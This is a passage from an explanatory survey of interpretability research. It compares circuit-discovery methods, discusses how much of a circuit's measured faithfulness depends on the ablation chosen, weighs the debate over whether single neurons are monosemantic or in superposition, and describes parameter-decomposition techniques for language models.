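EAP-IG and RelP often gave different results about which components matter. Their scores on the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Changing the method also altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' component-level circuits for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 with EAP-IG and about 0.38 with RelP.

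The order reverses for neurons. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.16, whereas one method's circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of at most 0.12 across pairs of tasks. The two methods still select few of the same neurons, but the selection depends more on the task than on the method.

Some of the disagreement may arise because the methods estimate different things. Li and Subramani used RelP to estimate the effect of putting clean activations into a corrupted run, which tests whether a unit can help restore the answer. EAP-IG averages over points between the two prompts. Even exact patching can identify different parts of a circuit depending on the direction of the patch, as the "Nobel Peace Prize" example showed.

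Anyone who claims to have found "the" circuit for a task therefore needs to name the method and the size of the units. Overlap between two tasks also needs a baseline. A 50% overlap would be striking if the same method usually found none between unrelated tasks, but it would be ordinary for EAP-IG on these components.

Removing a circuit is also a different test from running it alone. Makou and colleagues rejected EAP-IG for their copying task because it scores each connection independently and can keep connections that don't form a working circuit. In all but their two smallest models, EAP-IG circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%. Li and Subramani tested whether the model needed each circuit, so their results don't show whether any of the circuits could perform a task alone.

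### The ablation helps define the task

The results of testing a circuit can depend on the method as much as the results of searching for one. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the original test of the indirect object circuit with small changes, such as ablating connections instead of whole heads, using values from another prompt instead of averages, or ablating at every token position. The score, originally 87%, could rise above 100% or fall below 0%, which meant the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. Even with one method, the score varied so much between prompts that a good average could hide many failures.

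Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly determines what the circuit has to do, so this isn't just measurement error. Their example is a tiny transformer, with weights compiled from a known program, that reports what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing the connection's value with one from another input therefore changes nothing, which makes the connection look unnecessary, but setting it to zero destroys the position information, which makes it look essential.

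Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a similar case in a trained model. Qwen3-0.6B answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result held on rephrased and new questions. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values on other capital questions barely changed the lead. The neurons supply a nearly constant signal that the answer depends on, with no sign of information about the particular city, though from the zeroing results alone they could easily be mistaken for a "capital cities" circuit.

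The shared components in the six-task comparison probably do more than provide a constant background of this kind. If that were all they did, replacing their activations with averages would have done much less harm than setting them to zero. But mean necessity for EAP-IG was 0.59 with averages and 0.56 with zeros. However, the averages may also have destroyed some of the background, since they combined prompts with different wording at each token position.

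### Several circuits that pass the same test

Even with the method fixed, many circuits can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. These circuits had an average of 536 valid interpretations each as sequences of logic gates.

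When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of valid explanations for each gate fell as they added gates, up to four, and then did not change significantly. If varied training were the main reason a behaviour has many circuits, one would expect the number to rise. A network with more to do may have less spare capacity for alternatives. But these networks computed every gate from the same two inputs on every example, whereas a language model learns many skills that it rarely uses.

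Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for the indirect object circuit 20 times, penalising overlap with earlier circuits. Together, the 20 circuits used 7,382 different connections, and only 11 appeared in all of them. Starting from those 11, the researchers found a circuit of three connections that chose the right name 86.7% of the time when they ran it alone. The connections go from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output.

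This tiny circuit probably works because head 10.7, one of the negative name movers that Wang and colleagues found, attends evenly to the whole sentence. It must do so because nothing feeds its queries and keys. The head therefore lowers the repeated name's score twice as much as the other name's, which leaves the other name with the higher score. In the intact model the head attends selectively, so the isolated circuit does the task differently from the model.

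The three connections still matter to the intact model, although removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. Ablating one part at a time would miss these connections, as it would miss the overlapping detectors for addition.

The circuits vary partly because they only have to choose between two names, which is much easier than reproducing the model's whole output. Chen and colleagues ran another search method with each goal. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6.4% when they only had to choose the right name, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

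Chen and colleagues attribute the many circuits to superposition. They prove that if connections contribute roughly additively to the output, some very different subsets of connections must produce nearly the same result, because there are so many subsets. The proof shows why a search can find alternative circuits, but not whether the intact model relies on them. Superposition usually means that unrelated features share neurons, which the proof doesn't require.

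Yavuz measured redundancy among neurons by trying every subset of a small group. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Copying 12 neurons' activations from a question about only who the main character was often changed the answer from Scar to Simba. Across three models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, this worked for 28 combinations of model and question. In 17 of them, two subsets with no neurons in common could each make the model favour the wrong answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident, but only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, but it makes sense that many different small changes can flip an answer that was already close.

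### Whether different circuits do the same thing

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) searched for the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software. About half of the combinations produced a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, compared with about 0.3% for random circuits of typical size. About 48% of the circuits were mainly in early layers and 44% mainly in late layers, so two competent analysts could easily give contradictory accounts of where the model does the task.

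Makou and colleagues had concluded that different circuits for their copying task were interchangeable. Mahale found that agreement in what the circuits did was barely above chance (0.015, where 1 is complete agreement). The two results don't necessarily conflict. Makou and colleagues used one search method and varied the words in the prompts, after choosing settings that gave faithful circuits. Mahale varied the method, the ablation and the measure of success, and a third of the resulting circuits had only ten connections. Many of these small circuits may not do the task well enough to count as alternative explanations of it.

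### Which explanations the comparison can separate

Li and Subramani suggest three reasons why component-level circuits overlap. Every task may need the MLP blocks, for example to store knowledge or turn tokens into useful representations. Superposition may lead tasks with different features to share a component. Training may also favour reusable steps because they help a model generalise.

The experiment is most informative about the size of the units. The specificity gap is much larger for neurons than for whole blocks, as one would expect if blocks are too coarse, although removing less probably also contributes.

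The remaining damage is harder to explain. In Gemma 2 2B, removing another task's neuron-level circuit still reduced accuracy on addition, CopyColors and the ARC tasks by 26% to 31%. Compression could cause this, as could a few general-purpose neurons, or the removal could produce activations that later layers rarely receive in normal use. Comparing the damage from removing individual neurons would help distinguish these explanations, since removing a general-purpose neuron should harm many tasks at once.

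The experiment can't distinguish infrastructure from useful reuse, because in either case removing a shared component harms every task that needs it. The two may also be the same thing. Patching could show whether a shared block performs the same step each time, as it did for the addition feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Li and Subramani also followed a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, through its training. With a stricter threshold of 95% of examples, component reuse was 44% to 67% in the first 32 billion tokens and fell to 26% or less for most of the rest of training. This fall might count against the idea that training on varied text mainly builds general-purpose components, since one might expect that to increase reuse. However, the model performed near chance on most of the tasks until a final stage of training on selected data, so most of these circuits come from a model that couldn't yet do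 the tasks.

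## Single neurons in large language models

In the six-task comparison, removing the neurons behind one task still damaged other tasks. Most researchers had come to assume that single neurons do several unrelated jobs, which might explain the damage. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) contrasts a neuron that responds only to French text with one that responds to six unrelated phrases. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders.

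Late in 2026, several groups argued that individual neurons respond to far fewer unrelated concepts than earlier work had suggested. If they are right, compression explains less of the overlap between circuits than researchers thought, at least at the level of neurons.

### The neuron for cats and cars

The best-known polysemantic neuron, number 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now thinks that he and his colleagues misread such neurons. He presents this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), an essay he calls a working hypothesis.

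According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), he now thinks the neuron detects pointed shapes that open outwards like a V. Cat faces, fox faces, the fronts of cars, and some flames and jets of water contain this shape. Rounded shapes suppress the neuron.

Part of the error came from feature visualisation, a method that adjusts an image step by step until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training images include many cats and dogs. According to *推翻一切！* (高, 2026), another Chinese report on the essay, the method therefore tended to add whiskers and fur to its images, which made a shape detector look like an animal detector.

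Cammarata also reinterprets the car detector whose signal seemed to spread into dog neurons, the case that first suggested superposition to Olah and colleagues. He now thinks that those neurons detect objects facing the camera with two symmetrical sides, and that their signal feeds separate circuits for cars and dogs. If the car signal were spread across unrelated neurons, some later neuron would have to respond to that particular combination to recover it. Cammarata reports that nothing in the network does this, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

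The V-shape label covers cases nobody had in mind when they labelled the neuron "cat and car", and it predicts what should turn the neuron off. But it is broad, and a broad enough label will fit many collections of photographs. Testing the neuron on a V drawn on a blank page, or a cat seen from behind, would check the label more directly.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata thinks neurons usually develop through what he calls "recursive generalization", sprouting offshoots during training as a tree branch sprouts smaller branches. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but the first and last strings have no obvious connection.

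Under superposition, a network with too few neurons puts unrelated things together because they seldom interfere. Under recursive generalization, its neurons cover broader categories. Cammarata modernised InceptionV1's architecture and trained versions of it over a 300-fold range of sizes. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular cars. He found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original network, which was trained on the same data.

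He also cut one layer of the original InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. The ten neurons responded to general patterns such as continuous curves and closed rings, not to arbitrary mixtures.

That last experiment is weaker evidence than it looks because, according to superposition theory, networks pack features together only when those features rarely occur together. Curves appear in nearly every photograph, so they often occur alongside other features. When Elhage and colleagues kept all the inputs to their small networks active, those networks also gave each neuron a single input. A network can also leave out features it has no room for instead of packing them together.

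### The 90% estimate

Cammarata's best-known figure concerns the two "poles" of each neuron. In most current language models, a neuron has two sets of input weights, $g$ and $u$, and its activation is

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

where $x$ is the residual stream. The neuron then adds $a\,w$ to the stream, where $w$ is its fixed output vector. SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and takes large negative ones close to zero, so the first factor acts as a gate. The second factor can have either sign, so the neuron can either add $w$ or subtract it. Each sign is one pole.

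In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

He warns against relying on the exact number, which depends on what counts as one thing and on whether weak activations are included. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with him. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated functions, but it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The analysis tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text.

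The figure is also limited evidence about whole neurons. If a neuron has one function when its activation is positive and an unrelated function when it is negative, both poles are clean, but ablating the neuron removes both functions.

A neuron can also come to respond to very different things through a series of sensible steps. 高 describes a neuron that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then to other yellow things, round things, dogs in fields of flowers and finally broccoli. Removing such a neuron could harm the recognition of both dogs and broccoli. Recursive generalization would explain why the two came to share a neuron, but it would not make it easier to remove only one of them.

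DeepTech深科技 describes a blind test of the team's explanations on 200 randomly chosen neurons. One AI agent wrote a description of each neuron. A second agent, without access to the neuron, used the description to write texts that should activate it and similar texts that should not. Among the descriptions of positive poles that the team could evaluate, 76% of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, as did 11% of the similar texts. A test like this exposes wrong descriptions, but it is unlikely to reveal a second function that a description leaves out.

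### Agreement circuits of about 200 neurons

Neurons would be poor units for tracing circuits if every behaviour used a large share of them, even if each neuron had a clear function. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons are needed for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They used four sentence patterns, such as "The athlete that the managers like", which should be followed by "does", not "do". For each pattern, they ranked neurons by their estimated effect on 300 pairs of sentences that differed only in grammatical number. They then kept the highest-ranked neurons and tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs.

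Let $m(C)$ be the average lead of the right verb over the wrong one when only circuit $C$ works normally and every other neuron has its average activation. For the full model the lead is $m(M)$, and with every neuron at its average it is $m(\varnothing)$. The two measures are

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

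where $\overline{C}$ is everything outside the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it does the whole job, and a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model can't do any of it. Suppose the lead is 5 in the full model and 1 with every neuron averaged. A circuit that gives a lead of 4.8 alone, and leaves 1.2 when removed, has a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.05.

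About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. These circuits were about as small as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features.

Earlier studies favoured autoencoders partly because they compared autoencoder features with the output of an MLP block instead of with its individual neurons. Each of the 4,096 numbers in that output is a sum over all the block's neurons. When Arora and colleagues measured the activations before this sum, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. Ranking the neurons with RelP, one of the two methods in the six-task comparison, closed the remaining gap with autoencoders. Because neurons are parts of the model itself, using them also avoids the unexplained remainder that autoencoders leave.

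In a second experiment, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for single steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and steering those neurons changed the answer.

Although the circuit is small, it may not be specific to agreement. Arora and colleagues measured only agreement, so the 200 neurons could all take part in other behaviours. The sentences also followed four fixed patterns, and in the six-task comparison few neurons recurred across the examples of a task. The result does show that neuron-level circuits need not be unmanageably large.

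### Keeping the 320 strongest neurons

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, measured how many neurons a model needs for all of its predictions at once. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP block consists of many small blocks called experts and a router sends each token to only a few of them. In each layer, the experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. For every token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of these and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

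Tigges and colleagues call this effect modest. If loss scales with parameter count by the exponent of 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured across the Pythia models, a 2.9% rise in loss corresponds roughly to a model with 30% fewer parameters. Weak activations therefore matter, though much less than their number suggests. The 320 neurons were also chosen afresh for each token, so a neuron discarded on one token could be essential on the next.

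They then examined what the strong firings do, not only whether the texts that activate a neuron look alike. For different firings, they traced a small sub-circuit made up of the earlier neurons that drove the neuron and the later neurons that used its output. They worked out the neuron's function from each sub-circuit and grouped similar sub-circuits into "modes". Two texts on different subjects can therefore belong to the same mode if the neuron performs the same function in both, and two uses of the same word can belong to different modes.

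Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for the vast majority of their causal effect. The rest had a few modes. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Grouping a neuron's sub-circuits into modes comes closer than a list of activating texts to showing whether circuits share the neuron, because it accounts for the neuron's connections. The number of modes still depends on how similar two sub-circuits must be to be grouped together. Rare modes can also matter more than their share of a neuron's effect suggests. A mode responsible for 1% of that effect could be a large part of some rare behaviour, and someone who removed the neuron to suppress its main function would damage that behaviour without noticing.

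Tigges and colleagues tested written descriptions of the neurons in three ways:

- A judge model with the description could tell text that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time.
- Activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron, in the range where it fires strongly.
- An agent could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

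The second result is the most informative because it shows that the description captures what the model uses. The text that activates a neuron most strongly is much easier to tell apart from random text than from similar text that doesn't activate it strongly. testingthewaters argued that the choice of text determines how hard interpretation is, and also points out that nobody knows whether these methods work on commercial models with unpublished architectures.

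### Twenty-three models

The sparsity figures of Tigges and colleagues come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen of these were dense, meaning they have no router and every token passes through every neuron. The study measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token for loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

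In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons rose in every family:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
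| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Some of the increase comes from depth. The smallest Gemma 3 model has 18 layers and the largest has 62, so the number needed per layer rises about sixfold, from roughly 780 to 4,600. The test is also stricter for larger models because their loss is lower, so 2.9% of it is a smaller amount.

If large models have separate neurons for finer distinctions, as Cammarata found in image models, more neurons should be active on each token even if each has a single job. An increase in neurons per token therefore doesn't mean that each neuron has more jobs. The increase does make it harder to explain everything a model does on a token, because the explanation gets longer as models grow. It is compatible with the agreement circuits of 200 neurons, since choosing between "does" and "do" is a tiny part of predicting the next word.

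The study also questions how sparse the mixture-of-experts model is. Tigges and colleagues did not alter an additional shared expert that processes every token. If its neurons are counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking the shared expert's neurons together with the others lowers the share needed to 12%.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends an expert only certain kinds of token, there is little chance to see how that expert's neurons respond to other kinds. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective within those groups. Much of the selectivity in those two models therefore came from sorting the tokens. The group has not yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice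 of expert depends much less on what the token is.

### A neuron that writes "John"

Most older work judged a neuron by the text that activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what a neuron contributes to the model's output. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neuron 2760 of layer 28 is active both when the model has to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it contributes "John" to the output.

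An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John". The neuron also shows why the sign of an activation matters. Its gate opens only for negative activations, so it writes "John" by subtracting its output vector.

To read output vectors, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian here is a table of how much each number in the final residual stream changes when one changes each number at an earlier layer. Averaging it over many prompts and token positions gives one matrix per layer, $J_\ell$. Multiplying a neuron's output vector $w$ by this matrix, and then by the matrix $W_U$ that turns the final stream into scores for tokens, gives

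$$\text{scores} = W_U\, J_\ell\, w$$

The tokens with the highest scores indicate what the neuron tends to promote (or the lowest, if it subtracts the vector).

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

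The hand-built rotation network prompted the guess that language models use one set of neurons to detect many contexts that call for the same word. The "John" neuron is consistent with that guess. If so, the model is reusing the neuron for both facts, so switching it off would weaken both, and dividing its output more finely would not separate them.

### Facts spread over many neurons

Shone and Dunlap cite Nanda and colleagues (2023) and Chughtai and colleagues (2024) for the view that factual recall is spread over many neurons, which had counted as a reason to give up on neurons as units of analysis. In Shone and Dunlap's own experiments, too, making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. However, those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

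Simple arithmetic shows why ablating a single neuron has so little effect. Suppose 40 neurons each add 0.2 to the right answer's lead over its nearest rival, and the rest of the model lowers that lead by 4, so the right answer leads by 8 − 4 = 4. Switching off any one of the 40 reduces the lead to 3.8, and the model gets the answer wrong only when at least 21 are off.

"Distributed" can mean two things. In the AND network that Newgas trained, a neuron's activation can be interpreted only if one knows how the others are combined with it. In the second kind of distribution, each neuron provides a hint that makes sense on its own. If a model is asked who wrote the fourth Gospel, for example, the hints might include the Bible, the apostles and men's first names, as well as "John". The results of Shone and Dunlap favour this second kind, which resembles the overlapping rules of thumb that language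 models use for arithmetic.

Meaningful hints would also help explain how a model could know more facts than it has neurons if its neurons are not in superposition, a question Linsefors (2026) discusses in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 hints from 100, so facts could greatly outnumber neurons. The combinations still take up space in the weights, which must record which hints go with which subject.

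Related neurons are easier to find than an arbitrary code, but they are presumably used for neighbouring facts too, so switching off enough of them to erase one fact is likely to damage others. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

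### Whether "one concept at a time" counts against superposition

Because circuits in superposition are seldom active together, a heavily compressed network should also seem to do one thing at a time.

The strength of this effect can be calculated for the hand-built network. Each of its neurons serves about 23 unrelated circuits, and at most 2 of the 2,000 circuits are active on any input. If those two are chosen at random, a neuron that is on has about a 0.6% chance of serving both. In a sample of the neuron's firings, more than 99% would each be caused by just one circuit, even though the network is compressed by design.

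By the same reasoning, the sparsity that Tigges and colleagues found is not evidence against superposition, because sparsity is a condition for it. Finding that most firings of a neuron each have one clear function is not evidence against superposition either, unless those functions are the same or related.

However, Shone and Dunlap's result is stronger because they looked at what neurons write. A neuron writes the same vector, or its negative, whichever circuit turned it on. If it serves 23 circuits, it writes to all 23 every time it fires, and 22 of those contributions are noise. In the hand-built network, each neuron's outgoing weights contain parts for all its circuits at comparable strengths, so decoding them would produce a mix of unrelated concepts. If the output vectors of most neurons in Llama each decode to one concept, those neurons are probably not packed in this way.

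The strength of this argument depends on how well the lens works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that the lens works mainly with single tokens, while many concepts take several. It can also miss signals to later neurons that don't correspond to any word, such as "this line is inside a list". In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens's readings were most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model. Earlier readings were noisy, and later ones just resembled the output.

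Averaging over all contexts can also make a connection look weak if a later circuit responds to the neuron only in the rare contexts where that circuit is active. If superposition gives a neuron a second function in rare contexts, the averaged lens is poorly suited to finding it.

Neurons could also be free of superposition while the residual stream is not. Llama 3.1 8B has about 112 neurons for every dimension of its stream, so their output vectors can't all be perpendicular. Linsefors expects superposition in the stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons. She thinks superposition in both would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile.

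On this view, a researcher could understand every neuron and still misread the connections between them. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies weights that connect two understandable parts of a model but do nothing useful. Such weights can arise just because the two parts read and write overlapping directions in the residual stream. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused over millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. A diagram drawn from the weights alone would show these unused connections as links between circuits.

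### Measurements that would separate the views

The two accounts differ most clearly on whether the modes that share a neuron are related. Under recursive generalization they should be, while under superposition they should mostly be unrelated. People can find a link between almost any two things, so testing this requires a control. Researchers could show judges pairs of modes, half from the same neuron and half from different neurons in the same layer, without saying which are which. If the judges didn't rate the same-neuron pairs as more closely related, the grouping would look arbitrary.

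Researchers could also count how often the two jobs occur in the same passage. Related jobs, such as detecting Trump and detecting MAGA hats, should occur together far more often than by chance. If two jobs share a neuron because they rarely interfere, they should occur together at about the chance rate or below it. The count should include weak activations and rare modes, which the 2026 studies mostly left out.

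Neither measurement would show whether the model depends on superposition. To test that, one would look for a feature that no single neuron represents, and for later neurons that respond to the right combination of neurons but not to its parts. Cammarata looked for such later neurons in the car circuit and found none. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found the opposite in their small network, where moving activations onto another input's set of neurons switched the answer. A direct test would be to make the same swap in a language model, using sets of neurons whose individual descriptions have nothing in common. If the swap changed the behaviour as predicted, the descriptions of single neurons would leave out part of the computation, however well they predicted when each neuron fires.

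## Splitting a language model's weights into separate mechanisms

Even if every neuron had a clear role, the attention heads would remain unexplained. The hand-built network suggests a different unit of analysis, the term that each circuit adds to the weights. Subtracting one circuit's term doesn't harm the other circuits. Parameter decomposition is a family of methods that look for such terms in a trained network, where they aren't known in advance.

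### One weight in ten input-output maps

In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) trained a small network whose circuits have to share weights. It has 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and 10 outputs, and few inputs are active at a time. Each output should equal a weighted sum of the inputs, with coefficients drawn at random between 0 and 3.

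Let $e_j$ be the five weights leaving input $j$, and $d_i$ the five weights entering output $i$. When only input $j$ is active, output $i$ is the input's value times $d_i \cdot e_j$, so training pushes the network towards

$$d_i \cdot e_j \approx A_{ij}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the target coefficient. The five numbers in $d_1$ have to satisfy ten of these conditions, one for each input. Deleting any one of the five would change how output 1 responds to practically every input, so none of them belongs to a single input's circuit.

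The circuits still differ, because each input has its own direction in the space of weights. When only input $j$ is active, only the component of a change to $d_1$ along $e_j$ affects the output. However, ten directions in five dimensions can't all be perpendicular.

Chrisman and colleagues find these directions by comparing the output for each input with the output for another, randomly chosen input, and calculating how the difference would change with each weight (its gradient). They then learn a set of directions such that the few most relevant ones nearly reproduce this gradient. When they allowed ten directions, each matched one input, and the error in the gradients was 6.4%. Coefficients calculated from the directions agreed well with the true ones ($r^2 = 0.92$). Some of the mismatch may come from the network itself, since five hidden units can't reproduce ten arbitrary sums exactly.

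Gradients describe only small changes to the weights. The method also did less well on a real model. In one attention block of a small language model trained on children's stories, 100 directions left an error of 40%. The directions indicate how to alter a circuit, but they don't add up to the network's weights, so they don't fully describe what the weights contain.

### Rank-one subcomponents

Another line of work requires the parts to add up to the original weights. It began with *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, which also introduced the toy model that computes 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons. For each input, the paper's method used gradients to estimate which parts mattered most, ran only those parts, and adjusted all the parts until the output matched the original network's. It recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, but each part had as many numbers as the whole network,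 so storing the parts of a large model would take too much memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the parts much smaller, replaced the gradient estimates with a trained predictor, and tested the parts with random ablations.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible, and decomposed a whole language model for the first time. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as

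$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each term is a rank-one matrix, which Bushnaq and colleagues call a subcomponent. It takes the dot product of its input with a "read" vector $V_c$ and multiplies a "write" vector $U_c$ by the result. Subcomponents in different matrices can be grouped into larger parameter components, but the researchers rarely found this necessary.

A two-by-two matrix is enough to show how such a sum can separate circuits that share every weight:

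$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 4 & -2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose one circuit receives the input (1, 1) and another receives (1, −1). The term that reads (1, −1) contributes nothing when the input is (1, 1), and vice versa. Removing one circuit's term therefore doesn't affect the other circuit, whereas setting the 3 to zero would damage both.

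The same matrix is also a sum of other pairs of rank-one terms, most of them useless for this purpose. Training therefore has to favour the right ones, and Bushnaq and colleagues set four requirements:

| Requirement | Meaning | How training encourages it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter-faithful | The parts add up to the original weights | An extra matrix supplies any remainder, and a penalty keeps it small |
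| Minimal | Each token needs as few parts as possible | A penalty on the number of parts in use |
| Mechanistically faithful | Any set that includes the needed parts gives the original output | Random and adversarial ablation of all the other parts |
| Simple | Each part contains as little machinery as possible | The rank-one form, and a penalty on parts that many tokens need |

The rank-one form doesn't guarantee simplicity. If two unrelated circuits read the same direction, the sum of their terms is $(U_A + U_B)V^\top$, which is still rank one. The penalty on frequent use is lower if they are split. For a batch of 32,768 tokens, the penalty is 7.0 for one subcomponent needed on half of the tokens, and 6.5 in total for two subcomponents each needed on a quarter. Bushnaq and colleagues still saw signs in some decompositions that subcomponents had two unrelated functions, one when the input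 pointed along the read vector and another when it pointed against it. Neurons in current language models can have two poles for a similar reason.

### Choosing the worst ablations

A second network, trained alongside the subcomponents, estimates how much each one matters on each token. Its estimate, the causal importance $g$, runs from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by

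$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r, \qquad 0 \leq r \leq 1$$

and penalises any change in the model's output. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays fully on. One with an importance of 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1, depending on $r$, and the output should stay the same whatever the combination of strengths.

This is stricter than switching off all the unneeded parts together. Suppose two parts add 5 and −5 to a score. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5, so the method should count both as important.

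The stricter rule also excludes decompositions that only memorise the training texts. Such a decomposition could have a separate part for each text that produces the right output on that text, plus a final part that makes all the parts sum to the model's weights. If only one part ran at a time, it would reproduce the model's outputs perfectly without explaining how the model works. It fails when parts made for other texts can also be switched on.

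Random values of $r$ miss most of the harmful combinations. Suppose 10,000 unneeded parts each shift a score by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Random values typically shift the score by about 0.3, but keeping only the parts that raise it raises it by 50. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without an adversary, an optimiser could find ablations that left the model worse than guessing. So they train an adversary that adjusts $r$ to maximise the damage.

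An adversary with complete freedom would be too strict a test. In the hand-built network, inactive circuits add small errors that mostly cancel, and an adversary could remove only the negative errors, which would make every inactive circuit look important. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same values of $r$ for every text in a batch, so that it has to find systematic faults instead of exploiting the noise on one text. They don't know how strong the adversary should be.

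### Ten thousand subcomponents

The test model has 67 million parameters and four layers, each with six attention heads and 3,072 neurons. It was trained on part of the Pile, a large collection of varied text. Bushnaq and colleagues left out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back, and decomposed the other 24, which contain about 28 million parameters. They started with 38,912 subcomponents, and 9,972 were in use after training. Processing a token required an average of 205 of those, or 2.1%.

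The decomposition used an average of about 415 subcomponents per matrix, and a matrix in this model has at most 768 independent directions. If training had packed far more mechanisms into each matrix than it has dimensions, the count would probably be higher. The count is only suggestive, because it leaves out mechanisms that almost no token needs and any that the method failed to separate. Individual matrices may also be well above the average.

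The subcomponents reproduce the model's behaviour only approximately:

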